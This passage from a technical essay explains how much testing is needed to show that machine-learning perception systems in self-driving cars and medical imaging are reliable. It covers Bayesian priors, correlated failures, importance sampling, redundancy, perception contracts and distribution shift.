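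The method also cannot support a claim that the car is better than the engineering goal, however far it drives, because the assessor gave no reason to believe that. After a single death, with 90 percent prior confidence and the lowest possible rate that Zhao and colleagues use, one death in 10¹⁵ miles, their formula requires about 1.6 billion miles, compared with 435 million by the ordinary method. This is because the least favourable prior now places the good designs at that lowest rate, where a death is almost impossible, so the death is strong evidence that the design is bad. The requirement is less severe if the assessor can justify more detailed beliefs. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference as the assessor specifies more of the prior.

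### Where 90 percent could come from

The natural source of prior confidence is a track record. If a company's methods have succeeded in n projects out of n, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that the next project succeeds at

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

for someone with no earlier opinion. Eight successes out of eight give 90 percent. But here a success is a car that causes at most one death in about 10 billion miles, and confirming that for one earlier design would take 27.5 billion miles without a death. No carmaker has eight such designs.

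Zhao and colleagues look instead to the parts of the car that don't use machine learning. A simple subsystem that brings the car to a safe stop might be verified conventionally, with written requirements and proofs, and experience with similar subsystems could then support a high θ. This works only if the subsystem can prevent nearly all the deaths that the detector's mistakes would otherwise cause. A radar system that brakes for any large object ahead may prevent nearly all of them on an empty road, but not on a crowded street, where it must ignore most of what it detects. Zhao and colleagues say that more research is needed on how to support strong enough prior beliefs.

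Mechanistic explanation could reduce the testing required, and the formula shows by how much. Suppose engineers inspect the detector's internal features, and 95 percent of designs that meet the goal pass the inspection but only 20 percent of the others do. Passing multiplies the odds that the design meets the goal by 4.75. This reduces the required testing by ln(4.75) ÷ (p − ε), or about 144 million miles, for any assessor who would otherwise have needed at least that many. An assessor who initially gave the design a 50 percent chance of meeting the goal would need 129 million miles instead of 273 million. If 90 percent of the designs that miss the goal also pass, the inspection saves only 5 million miles.

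Nobody has measured these pass rates for a pedestrian detector. The reduction in testing is probably nearer the lower figure, because a larger one would require the inspection to catch most kinds of bad design, not only those that depend on orange shirts.

Knowing how a program works can also show which tests are unnecessary. Ray and Thakkar (2026), in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, describe a simple safety monitor that can go wrong only when its input is 50 or more, which happens in 0.57 percent of uses. Once a mathematical solver has proved from the code that inputs below 50 can't cause a failure, testers can ignore them, and each test on the remaining inputs is as informative as about 176 random ones. On programs whose failures are rare and concentrated like this, their tool needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than random testing. It works on conventional programs with whole-number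 inputs, not on neural networks. An equivalent for the detector would be a proof that it never misses an upright adult within 20 metres in daylight. The company could then use all its tests on other cases.

### Trials that are not independent

All these calculations treat each mile or decision as an independent trial. Camera frames are not independent, as the detector that stopped detecting a vehicle for 16 seconds showed. Suppose a developer tests on a million frames from 2,000 encounters with pedestrians, 500 frames each, and finds no miss. If the detector usually detects a given person in every frame or in none, the developer has about 2,000 trials, and the bound is 0.15 percent instead of 0.0003 percent.

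Even a slight doubt about whether tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) extends conservative Bayesian inference to tests in which one failure makes the next more likely. In one example, software with an engineering goal of one failure in 100,000 passes 100,000 tests. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99 percent upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000, but if the assessor starts with a 0.35 percent probability that outcomes tend to cluster, the bound is one in ten.

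The suspicion has this effect because a clean record makes it more probable. Software that only just meets the goal has a 37 percent chance of passing 100,000 independent tests. If the outcomes are perfectly correlated, the software passes either all the tests or none, and even poor software will probably pass them all. A clean record therefore raises the probability of perfect correlation from 0.35 percent to about 1 percent, which is all the doubt that a claim made with 99 percent confidence allows. Further clean tests raise that probability further, and confidence in the software eventually falls. A few isolated failures can help, because they show that the outcomes are not perfectly correlated.

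One failure in ten is the most pessimistic reading of the evidence, and few engineers would believe that software with that record fails so often. But Salako and Zhao give realistic reasons why a test run without failures could be misleading. The test inputs may have been unusually easy, or the procedure that generated them may have left out the ones on which the software fails. More tests of the same kind can't rule out either explanation, so the company has to examine how it chose its routes and hours of driving.

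### New cities and new software

Because failure rates vary with conditions, *CUBICS* (2026), a method for assessing perception systems, estimates a separate rate for each kind of situation. Zhao and colleagues calculate how much more testing is needed when an assessor doubts that a rate carries over to new conditions. Suppose a car has driven the 69 million miles it needed in one city and is then moved to another. If the assessor is 99 percent confident that the new city is no more dangerous for the car, the car needs about 19 million more miles there without a death. If the assessor is 80 percent confident, it needs about 170 million. That is more than it needed in the first city, because the assessor now has a weaker reason to expect the car to be safe.

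The same figures apply to a software update if the assessor is 99 or 80 percent confident that the new version is no worse than the old one. At 25 miles per hour, the taxi company's fleet drives about 15 million miles a month. If the company updates the software monthly, no version will complete 19 million miles, let alone 275 million. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a bad repair can increase the failure rate by any amount, and that only a long run without failures can show that a repair hasn't increased it.

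Companies would like to point instead to a falling rate of takeovers, in which a safety driver takes control of a self-driving car because something seems wrong. Takeovers are far more common than crashes, but Zhao and colleagues warn that a falling rate doesn't prove the car is getting safer. Drivers sometimes take over without need, and sometimes fail to notice a danger and avoid a crash only by luck. As the car improves, they may also trust it more and watch it less, which would lower the takeover rate even if the remaining errors were just as deadly. And a trend over twenty updates is weak evidence about the twenty-first, which may have made the car worse.

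A company can limit the damage from such a mistake by expanding slowly. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes recent work on "confidence bootstrapping", in which a company deploys its cars in stages. The company bases each stage on a conservative estimate of the chance that the fleet will get through the next period without a failure, and safe driving in one stage raises the estimate for the next. The public still bears some risk while the evidence accumulates, but a small fleet exposes fewer people to it.

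### Failures that nobody notices

The rule of three bounds the rate of failures that testers record. If they notice only half of all failures, the bound on the true rate is 6 ÷ n. Undercounting hardly affects death rates, because people almost always report deaths, but it matters for dangerous misses that end without a collision. Littlewood and Strigini observed that as computers made it easier to run many simulated tests, the main doubt shifted from the number of tests to whether testers could trust the equipment that ran them and judged the results.

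Judging the results can take longer than running the tests. To show that it meets Lala's benchmark of one fatal miss in 182 million decisions, the pedestrian detector would need to make 546 million decisions in a row without a miss. If a person checked each one in five seconds, the job would take about 760,000 hours, or 380 years of full-time work, and the checkers would have to overlook fewer than one miss in 182 million decisions. A second neural network could check the images much faster, but it would record a success whenever both networks overlooked the same pedestrian.

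## Ways to support a low rate with fewer tests

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help…*, estimated the cost of labelling enough camera frames by hand to show by direct testing that a car's perception is safe enough for German roads. In their cheapest scenario, the car has to be ten times as safe as a human driver, perception errors are allowed to cause half of its fatal accidents, and people label one frame for every ten metres driven. They would have to label 1.5 trillion frames. At five minutes a frame and the minimum wage, this would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's gross domestic product in 2019.

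Engineers have several ways to support a claim of a low failure rate with less testing. Each replaces some of the tests with an assumption, so a regulator who accepts the result has to accept the assumption too.

### Simulating the dangerous cases

A simulator that reproduces ordinary driving spends nearly all its time on scenes in which nothing goes wrong. With importance sampling, engineers simulate the dangerous scenes far more often than they occur and then correct for having done so. Each failure gets a weight:

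weight = (how often such a scene occurs in reality) ÷ (how often it occurs in the test)

The estimated failure rate is the sum of these weights divided by the number of runs.

Suppose one in 1,000 pedestrian encounters happens on a rainy night. The detector misses 1 percent of pedestrians on rainy nights and none at other times, so its overall miss rate is one in 100,000. Random simulation would need about 10 million encounters to produce 100 misses, which is enough to estimate the rate to within about 20 percent.

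The engineers instead make half of the simulated encounters rainy nights. These are 500 times as common as in reality, so each miss counts as 1/500 of a miss. In 20,000 encounters, 10,000 of them on rainy nights, the detector should again miss about 100 pedestrians. Together these count as 0.2 of a miss, so the estimated miss rate is 0.2 ÷ 20,000, or one in 100,000. The estimate is as precise as before but takes 1/500 as many runs.

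This works because the engineers knew where the misses were. If the detector also misses one pedestrian in 100,000 in ordinary conditions, its true miss rate doubles. The 10,000 ordinary encounters in the test have a 90 percent chance of containing no such miss, in which case the engineers will report about half the true rate. If one occurs, it counts as two misses, because ordinary encounters are half as common in the test as in reality. The estimate then jumps to 11 in 100,000, more than five times the true rate. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), which applies importance sampling to language models, calls this problem under-coverage.

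The certification company DNV describes two precautions in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*. Engineers reserve some tests for ordinary conditions, as in the example, to have some chance of finding unexpected failures. They also train a simple statistical model to predict which scenes will cause a failure, and choose each new test near the predicted boundary between safe and unsafe scenes. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026), the research behind DNV's account, adds a formula for an upper confidence bound on the failure rate. The method gave tighter bounds than random simulation for a cruise control system and a drone.

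Savings can be much smaller than 500-fold. Arief (2025), in *Certifiable Failure Rate Validation Using Importance Sampling + Deep Learning*, reports needing 4.1 times fewer samples across eight driving scenarios. The main obstacle to larger savings is the number of conditions that can vary. Two or three numbers describe a car following another car, but a street scene needs thousands, and Arief calls such high-dimensional problems a major challenge. Engineers can get an upper bound on the failure rate by drawing a boundary that is sure to enclose all the failures, but the bound becomes loose when there are many dimensions.

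Searching for failures can be useful even when it produces no failure rate. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes tests of a commercial self-driving truck in which another vehicle merged into the truck's lane while noise distorted the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. Two search methods found failures where random testing had found none.

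A simulator also introduces an error that more runs can't reduce. If real rain leaves drops on the lens and simulated rain does not, the detector might miss 1 percent of pedestrians in simulation but 3 percent on real rainy nights. Another million runs would only make the engineers more confident in the wrong figure. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), a review of this problem, recommends reporting uncertainty about the simulator separately from uncertainty due to chance.

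The size of the error matters because it adds directly to the bound. If the detector's results in simulation and in reality differ in at most a share g of encounters, then

real miss rate ≤ simulated miss rate + g

Engineers can measure g by recording real encounters, rebuilding each one in the simulator and comparing the results. But showing that g is below one in 100,000 takes 300,000 matched encounters without a difference, as many as a direct test of the detector would need. If they check only the rainy nights, 300 matched encounters are enough, because a 1 percent difference on such rare nights adds only one in 100,000 to the overall rate. For all other conditions, they still have to trust the simulator.

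*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) gives a way to calculate, with a stated confidence, how much a simulator's predictions can differ from a real system's behaviour. This method is more practical for a vehicle's position and speed than for a camera image of a wet street.

### Extrapolating from confidence scores

A test in which the detector finds the pedestrian may still show how close it came to a miss. The network gives every possible label a score, and a wrong label that scores 0.55 is closer to being chosen than one that scores 0.05. If engineers know how these scores vary, they may be able to estimate the failure rate without seeing any failures.

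Levy and Perl (2026) base a certification proposal on this idea in *Bounding the Black Box*. A regulator first publicly sets an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs over which it must hold, such as all images with up to a certain amount of glare or sensor noise. The developer then has to show that the system stays within the limit. Levy and Perl recommend two existing tools for this, RoMA and gRoMA, which work without access to the network's internals.

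Levy and Katz (2021), in *RoMA*, describe the calculation for a single image:

1. Take an image that the network classifies correctly.
2. Make at least a few hundred copies, each with small random changes to the pixels.
3. Run the network on every copy and record the highest score that it gives to any wrong label.
4. Fit a normal curve, the familiar bell shape, to these scores.
5. Read from the curve how often a wrong label would score above a chosen threshold.

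In one example, the wrong label scored 0.50 on average, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 0.06. The threshold of 0.60 was about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, so about 4 percent of altered copies would cross it. gRoMA repeats this calculation for many images of one category, averages the results, and uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the error in that average.

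Levy and Perl give the example of certifying a failure probability of one in a billion with 99 percent confidence, and note that Hoeffding's inequality lets the developer work out the number of samples in advance. They do not give the number. For quantities between 0 and 1 and a margin of error t, it is

n = ln(100) ÷ (2t²)

With t at one in a billion, n is 2.3 billion billion. A computer processing a million images a second would need 73,000 years. The failure-free bound from the previous section requires ln(100) ÷ 10⁻⁹, or 4.6 billion samples, which would take the same computer 77 minutes. Hoeffding's inequality requires 500 million times as many samples because it holds for any failure rate, including 50 percent, and does not account for the low variance of rare failures.

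gRoMA can reduce the number by assuming that the images' results all lie within five standard deviations of their average. The justification is again a fitted normal curve, so the saving depends on the curve having the right shape.

That is hard to check for very low rates. One in a billion is six standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. Among 10,000 altered copies, the most extreme score is usually about four standard deviations out, so the developer has no data on the part of the curve that determines the answer. A small error in the fit also has a large effect on the calculated rate. With 200 copies, the estimated standard deviation can easily be 5 percent too low, in which case a calculated rate of one in a billion would mean a true rate of about six in a billion.

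The larger danger is a rare kind of input to which the curve does not apply. Suppose one altered copy in a million contains a pattern of noise that makes the detector miss the pedestrian completely. A sample of 10,000 copies has a 99 percent chance of containing no such pattern, and the fitted curve could then give a failure rate of one in a billion when the true rate is a thousand times higher. Levy and Perl acknowledge that random sampling could miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness and lead regulators to certify an unsafe system.

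RoMA tests whether the scores fit a normal curve. Levy and Katz found that they did for only 1,282 of 10,000 test images. For the rest, RoMA applies a mathematical transformation to the scores and tests them again, and the transformed scores often pass. Passing shows that the curve fits the range of scores in the sample, but not that it fits scores far outside that range.

Levy and Perl cite comparisons in which RoMA came close to exact answers. Its results were within 1 percent on networks of 300 neurons. For a language model with random typing errors in its input, it gave a score of 94.44 percent when the true figure was 94.61 percent. But a failure rate of about 5 percent is easy to measure directly, so this is little evidence that RoMA can distinguish a failure rate of one in a million from one in a billion.

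In *gRoMA*, Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) tested the second tool with 100 images per category and a 5 percent margin of error, which is 50 million times as large as a failure rate of one in a billion. The network recognised small pictures of animals and vehicles, and its scores ranged from 99.52 percent for cats and ships to 99.91 percent for aeroplanes. The same network misclassified 6.3 percent of ordinary test pictures, but these errors don't lower its scores because gRoMA skips any picture that the network gets wrong in its unaltered form.

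gRoMA leaves out images in which the detector already misses the person, which is a serious omission for a pedestrian detector. Koopman's orange-shirt detector never finds the person in the grey coat, so that image would not enter the calculation. gRoMA would measure only how often small disturbances make the detector miss people in orange shirts, and the detector could score very well.

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic emergency braking system, but they don't report test results for one. They add up the failure probabilities for glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise, each weighted by how often it occurs, and compare the total with one in a billion per hour of operation. Sensor noise, which is always present, has a weight of 1. But RoMA's probabilities are per image, and a camera that takes ten frames a second produces 36,000 images an hour. Even with a failure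 probability of one in a billion per image, the system could fail once every 28,000 hours.

The certificate also covers only the agreed range of inputs. If the regulator specifies glare, scratches and noise, the certificate does not apply in fog. Levy and Perl rely on a runtime monitor to detect when the car has left the range.

The regulator's part of the proposal is more convincing than the calculation. If the regulator publishes the limit before testing, people can dispute it, and anyone can repeat the test to show that a system fails. A developer could keep this arrangement and count actual misses instead of fitting a curve, but the limit would then have to be high enough to check with a feasible number of tests.

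### Two sensors

If a car has two ways of detecting a pedestrian and they fail independently, neither has to be especially reliable. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, divides its perception system into one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. The company reasons that the chance of missing a critical object is the product of the two subsystems' chances of missing it, so it can validate each one separately against a much less demanding target.

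Using independent subsystems would greatly reduce the testing needed. Showing that a single system misses at most one pedestrian in 100 million takes 300 million encounters without a miss. Two independent subsystems that each miss one in 10,000 achieve the same rate together, and testing each takes only about 30,000 encounters. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that two independent networks would reduce the number of test frames needed from 1.5 trillion to 52 million, and three would reduce it to 1.5 million.

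If the failures are correlated, most of this gain disappears. For two subsystems that each miss a share p of pedestrians, Gottschalk and colleagues give the approximation

P(both miss) ≈ ρp + p²

where ρ is the correlation between the misses. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. Dividing by p shows that when the camera misses someone, the chance that the radar misses them too is about ρ + p. The table uses p = 1 in 10,000.

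| Correlation | Both miss | Improvement over one subsystem |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 100 million | 10,000 times |
| 0.0001 | 1 in 50 million | 5,000 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 990,000 | 99 times |
| 0.6 | 1 in 17,000 | 1.7 times |

A correlation of only 0.01 between camera and radar failures makes the pair about 100 times more likely to miss a person than if the failures were independent. At that correlation, the radar misses about one in 100 of the people whom the camera misses.

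Measuring the correlation between camera and radar misses does little to reduce the testing a company needs. To show that the radar catches 99 percent of the people the camera misses, the company needs about 300 camera misses, all of which the radar catches. A camera that misses one pedestrian in 10,000 takes 3 million encounters to produce 300 misses, the same number it would take to show directly that the pair misses at most one in a million. Gottschalk and colleagues conclude more generally that proving a low enough correlation requires essentially as much data as testing the whole system. Switching the camera off on a test track shows how the radar performs on dummies in the open, but not on the people a camera tends to miss.

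Experiments give little reason to assume independence. The best known is Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Six versions never failed in a million tests, and 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 127 expected from the individual failure rates if failures were independent. One version failed 2,297 times and another, from the other university, 936 times. If their failures were independent, they would have failed together about twice, but they did so 325 times.

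Most of the shared failures came from difficulties in the problem itself. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives the wrong answer in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. Others forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways. Some supporters of the multi-version approach attacked the experiment, and *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* accused them of misstating what it had done. Knight and Leveson had tested one small program and concluded only that using several versions may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless.

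Gottschalk and colleagues found even stronger correlations between neural networks. Pairs of networks that recognised handwritten letters or small photographs had correlations of 0.71 to 0.74 when they were trained on the same images. Giving them different designs made almost no difference. Training them on separate images reduced the correlation to between 0.57 and 0.66, but made them less accurate. Training networks specifically to fail on different images could bring the average correlation down to zero, but made each network worse.

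These networks were wrong on roughly 10 to 30 percent of images, and all of them used visual input. Camera and radar work on different physical principles, so their errors should be less correlated. In a toy experiment where each network saw a three-dimensional digit from a different side, the correlation fell further, but not enough to give the full reduction in tests. Mobileye's separation of sensors is therefore better than running two networks on one camera, but multiplying the subsystems' failure rates still requires evidence from cases in which one subsystem has failed. A company with a large fleet can collect such cases, and Mobileye says it draws on billions of miles of data from its driver-assistance customers.

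### Proving what can be proved

Another way to reduce testing is to analyze the perception system separately from the rest of the vehicle. Engineers can describe the steering and brakes with equations. If they can use those equations to prove that the vehicle stays safe as long as its perception errors remain within certain limits, they only have to test whether the errors stay within those limits.

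These limits are the perception contract mentioned earlier, an idea that Sayan Mitra, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, introduced with several colleagues. Quanta Magazine's *How to Guarantee the Safety of Autonomous Vehicles* compares it to driving with an inaccurate speedometer. A driver who knows the speedometer is never wrong by more than 5 miles per hour can avoid speeding by keeping its reading 5 below the speed limit. According to *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026), the real perception system's outputs must stay within the contract's limits, at least in some stated set of conditions, and the vehicle must remain safe whatever errors occur within those limits.

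Li, Yang and colleagues applied the method to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates in *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023). Their algorithm adjusts the limits and the permitted conditions until the proof succeeds. It can also identify conditions that might make the vehicle unsafe, such as a low sun. An operator could then prohibit camera landings when the sun is low, without waiting for a landing to go badly.

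The proof covers every sequence of errors within the limits, including sequences that no test has produced. It does not establish how often the errors exceed the limits, so testers still have to measure that by testing. To show by contract alone that a landing fails at most once in a billion flights, they would need about 3 billion flights in which the error stayed within its limits.

A contract also suits some tasks better than others. In Quanta's article, Dragos Margineantu of Boeing divides landing into aligning the aircraft with the runway and checking that the runway is clear. An alignment error is a distance or an angle, so engineers can set a limit for it. They can't set such a limit for missing an obstacle on the runway or a pedestrian, because the detector either reports it or doesn't. If the detector misses one, the controller doesn't have the information it needs to steer around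 it.

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) set the limits on perception error with a statistical method called conformal prediction. Engineers record the largest perception error in each of many runs. To get a limit that the next run's largest error has a 95 percent chance of staying within, they choose the value that about 95 percent of the recorded errors fall below. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution, but it assumes that the next run comes from the same conditions as the recorded ones.

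Geng and colleagues noticed that perception errors depend on where the vehicle is, so they set separate error limits for different places. They tried this on a one-tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to take a corner, where errors were largest. They recorded 4,000 five-second runs, using half to set the limits and the other half to check them. They then computed every path the car could take with errors inside the limits. With 95 percent confidence, the car would stay at least 21 centimetres from the walls. The calculation took 212 hours.

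Five percent is the chance that perception errors exceed the limits, not the chance of a crash. The car may crash far less often, but the proof can't establish a lower rate. As the target rate falls, this method soon needs as many runs as direct testing. To set a limit that errors exceed at most once in a billion runs, conformal prediction needs about a billion recorded runs, because with fewer, no recorded value is high enough to serve as the limit.

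Proof saves the most testing when it can rule out failure for nearly all inputs. Ray and Thakkar, whose tool for ordinary programs the previous section described, calculate how much. If a proof covers everything except a region that occurs in a share w of uses, and testers can draw their inputs directly from that region, the number of failure-free tests for a target rate τ falls from 3 ÷ τ to

3w ÷ τ

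For a target failure rate of one in a billion, the number of tests needed falls from 3 billion to 3 million if the region occurs once in 1,000 uses, and to 3,000 if it occurs once in a million. This calculation assumes that w, the region's frequency, is known exactly. If the region is really ten times as common, the same tests support only a failure rate ten times as high.

Levy and Perl report that exact proofs about neural networks become impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, which rules them out for a modern pedestrian detector. The taxi company could apply the formula to the car instead. It might prove from the car's speed and braking distance that a missed pedestrian can lead to a collision in only one encounter in 1,000, because in the others the person is too far away or not in the car's path. It could then test the detector only on the dangerous encounters. The proof would depend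 on assumptions about how fast people move, and a child running into the road could violate them.

### Using the network's structure to choose tests

The methods so far treat the network as a closed box or try to prove things about what surrounds it. In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) studied a camera system that detects obstacles on the track ahead of driverless freight trains. Their approach, by contrast, is called grey-box testing because it uses the network's internal structure without requiring anyone to explain what its parts mean.

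Testers can analyse the network's layers mathematically and divide all possible images into classes according to how the network processes them. They then test with random images, record which classes the images fall into, and calculate an upper confidence bound on the remaining error probability. Without this analysis, a tester can't tell whether 30,000 images exercised the whole network or only a small part of it. If one image in 10,000 belongs to a particular class, 30,000 random images have a 5 percent chance of missing that class entirely. A tester who knows the class exists can see that the test missed it and look for images that belong to it.

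This makes a test more informative, but it doesn't by itself produce a very low failure rate. Peleska and colleagues rely on redundancy to achieve one. Their design has three modules, each with two channels, and the train proceeds only if all three agree that the track is clear. They calculate fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours, even with cameras as the only sensors, and consider the system certifiable today for freight trains at up to 120 kilometres per hour. They set that speed limit because nobody had published reliable failure probabilities for camera-based detection on faster trains. The calculation assumes that the modules fail independently, but Gottschalk and colleagues found that their networks did not, even when trained on separate images.

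The classes may also group images in ways that hide a fault. The orange-shirt detector does not distinguish a person in a grey coat from the background, so that image could fall into the same class as an empty street. A tester who drew only empty streets from the class would record the whole class as tested and correct. To notice the problem, the tester would have to know what the images in a class have in common in the network's processing, and the analysis of the layers does not describe that in terms a person can understand.

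## Whether a measured rate holds in new conditions

The pedestrian detector that misses one person in 10,000 by day and one in 100 at night has an overall miss rate that is a weighted average of the two. If a share q of the people it encounters are out at night, the average is

r = (1 − q) × 0.0001 + q × 0.01

| Pedestrians encountered at night | Misses per million pedestrians | Share of misses at night |
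|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 199 | 50 percent |
| 5 percent | 595 | 84 percent |
| 30 percent | 3,070 | 98 percent |
| 50 percent | 5,050 | 99 percent |

The detector is the same in every row. Even when only one pedestrian in 20 is out at night, most of the misses happen then, so the company would learn very little about its main risk from further daytime testing.

A change in the mix affects a confidence bound too. Suppose a better detector finds all 30,000 pedestrians in a test, 5 percent of them at night. By the rule of three, its miss rate for that mix is at most one in 10,000. The company doesn't know when the remaining misses would occur, and in the worst case they would all occur at night. A service that encounters 30 percent of its pedestrians at night has six times as many of them, so its bound is six in 10,000. In general,

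new bound = old bound × the largest factor by which any condition has become more common

If one person in 1,000 wore a winter coat during the September tests and half of people wear one in January, coats are 500 times as common, and the bound on the failure rate rises from one in 10,000 to one in 20. If nobody wore a coat during the tests, the tests give no bound for January.

The formula assumes that the miss rate within each condition stays the same, but distribution shift can change those rates too. For example, a new camera might blur moving people at night, which would raise the miss rate at night even if the same number of people were out. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021), Dong, Huang and colleagues therefore combine the operational profile with evidence of how often small changes to an input alter the network's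 answer. They also recommend monitoring the main quantities in the calculation after deployment.

### A separate rate for each condition

An assessor can build these differences into a Bayesian calculation. In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* (2025), Peter Popov proposes doing this for self-driving cars by giving each driving condition its own uncertain accident rate and treating the mix of conditions as uncertain too.

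The assessor's starting beliefs work like an imaginary driving record. In Popov's example, the belief about the most dangerous of five conditions is equivalent to 2 accidents in 301 miles. The belief about the mix is equivalent to having seen 100 miles, 10 of them in that condition. The assessor then adds the real miles and accidents to these imaginary ones. For each condition, the expected share of driving and the expected accident rate are

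share = (imaginary miles + real miles in that condition) ÷ (all imaginary and real miles)

rate = (imaginary accidents + real accidents) ÷ (imaginary miles + real miles)

with a separate imaginary record for each of the two beliefs. The expected overall rate is the sum of share times rate over all the conditions.

Popov imagines five identical cars that drive 500 miles between them without an accident. The table applies these formulas to the example.

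| Condition | Share before | Share after | Accidents per 1,000 miles before | Accidents per 1,000 miles after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0% | 22.8% | 6.64 | 4.67 |
| 2 | 10.0% | 22.2% | 2.49 | 2.16 |
| 3 | 40.0% | 24.8% | 1.33 | 1.24 |
| 4 | 30.0% | 17.7% | 2.00 | 1.86 |
| 5 | 10.0% | 12.5% | 2.49 | 2.15 |
| All | 100% | 100% | 2.29 | 2.45 |

The expected accident rate falls in every condition because nobody crashed. The overall expected rate still rises, because the cars spent much more time in the most dangerous condition than the assessor had expected.

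A model with a single rate can't account for this, because it uses only total miles and total accidents. Before the drive, the assessor was 41 percent confident that the cars would have at most 2 accidents per 1,000 miles. After it, that confidence rises to 56 percent with a single rate and 54 percent with conservative Bayesian inference, but falls to 36 percent with separate rates. Popov concludes that conservative Bayesian inference is not always conservative. Its supporters can reply that it guarantees the most cautious answer only for cars with one fixed rate, and that Zhao and colleagues ask for extra evidence when conditions change. But a regulator who saw only the 54 percent figure would not know that the conditions had changed.

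Popov describes the example as contrived, and its accident rates are far higher than those of real robotaxis. The result also depends on treating the test drives as evidence of where the cars will drive later. If the company had deliberately tested on difficult roads and knew that its customers' journeys would follow the original mix, the expected rate would fall to 1.95 per 1,000 miles. A company should therefore estimate the mix from its customers' journeys rather than its test routes.

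Popov's calculation also assumes that experience in one condition is no evidence about the others. A single-rate model assumes the opposite, that a safe mile on an empty motorway is as good evidence about a crowded street as a safe mile driven there. Experience in one condition is probably some evidence about others, since a car that brakes well in the dry will have some of the same strengths in the rain. Popov acknowledges this and suggests modelling the connections between conditions, though their strength is hard to determine.

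The separate rates for each condition are most useful when a service moves to a new city. The assessor can keep those rates, weight them by how often each condition occurs in the new city, and ask for more driving only in conditions with little evidence. But somebody has to list the conditions first, and the list may omit the one that matters, such as clothing in the case of the orange-shirt detector.

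### Which hospital took the X-ray

Medical researchers have found networks that depended on conditions nobody had listed. In *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), Zech and colleagues trained a network on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health in Maryland. It scored an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two places, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana University.

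About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 percent of the NIH images. Rating every Mount Sinai patient as higher risk than every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, would have scored 0.861 on the combined set. The researchers showed that a network could easily learn to do this, because it could tell which of the two hospitals an image came from more than 99.9 percent of the time. They then selected training images so that pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. This raised the network's score on new images from those hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

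Testing at a third hospital was enough to reveal this fault, and the researchers worked out the likely cause without examining the network's internal features. However, a larger test set from the original two hospitals would have made the estimate more precise but still wrong for the third. The test set has to represent the hospitals that will use the software, and a developer who sells to hundreds of hospitals can't test at them all.

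In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar fault in networks that detected COVID-19 from X-rays. The networks scored above 0.99 on new images from the collections used in training, but about 0.7 on images from elsewhere. Many of the positive and negative training images had come from different collections, so anything that distinguished the collections also predicted the disease. Heatmaps and altered images suggested that the networks were using features such as the letters that technicians place on X-rays to mark left and right.

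An outside test again revealed that something was wrong. The explanation helped with deciding what to do next, since a developer who knows about the letters can crop them out instead of guessing from the score alone. An explanation also matters when the outside test goes well. Hospitals often use portable scanners for patients too ill to move, so a network that recognised portable scans could do well at many hospitals without detecting disease. It would fail in a clinic that used a portable scanner for everyone. A developer might think of testing for this, but if nobody did, examining the network would give a better chance of finding the problem.

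These networks are several years old, and their scores don't show how well the products hospitals can buy in 2026 perform. But other networks can have the same underlying problem, because training rewards any cue that predicts the labels, even one unrelated to the disease.

### Patients hidden in an average

Software can fail for one group of patients within the hospital where its developer tested it. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) studied a network for detecting pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. Its overall AUC was 0.87. The AUC was 0.94 for patients who already had a chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition, but 0.77 for patients without one, who most need the diagnosis.

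Suppose four in five of the collapsed lungs in a test set already have a drain, and the software misses 5 percent of those and 30 percent of the rest, or 10 percent overall. In an emergency department where no one has a drain yet, it misses 30 percent.

More images from the same hospital would not have corrected the average, because they would have contained the same proportion of drains. The researchers had to label the drains and calculate a separate score, which required medical knowledge but no access to the network. They also suggested searching for such groups by reviewing the software's errors and by clustering images according to the network's internal features. Clustering can reveal a group that nobody has named, but a person still has to work out what the images have in common. It therefore gives a partial view of the model's internals, well short of a mechanistic explanation.

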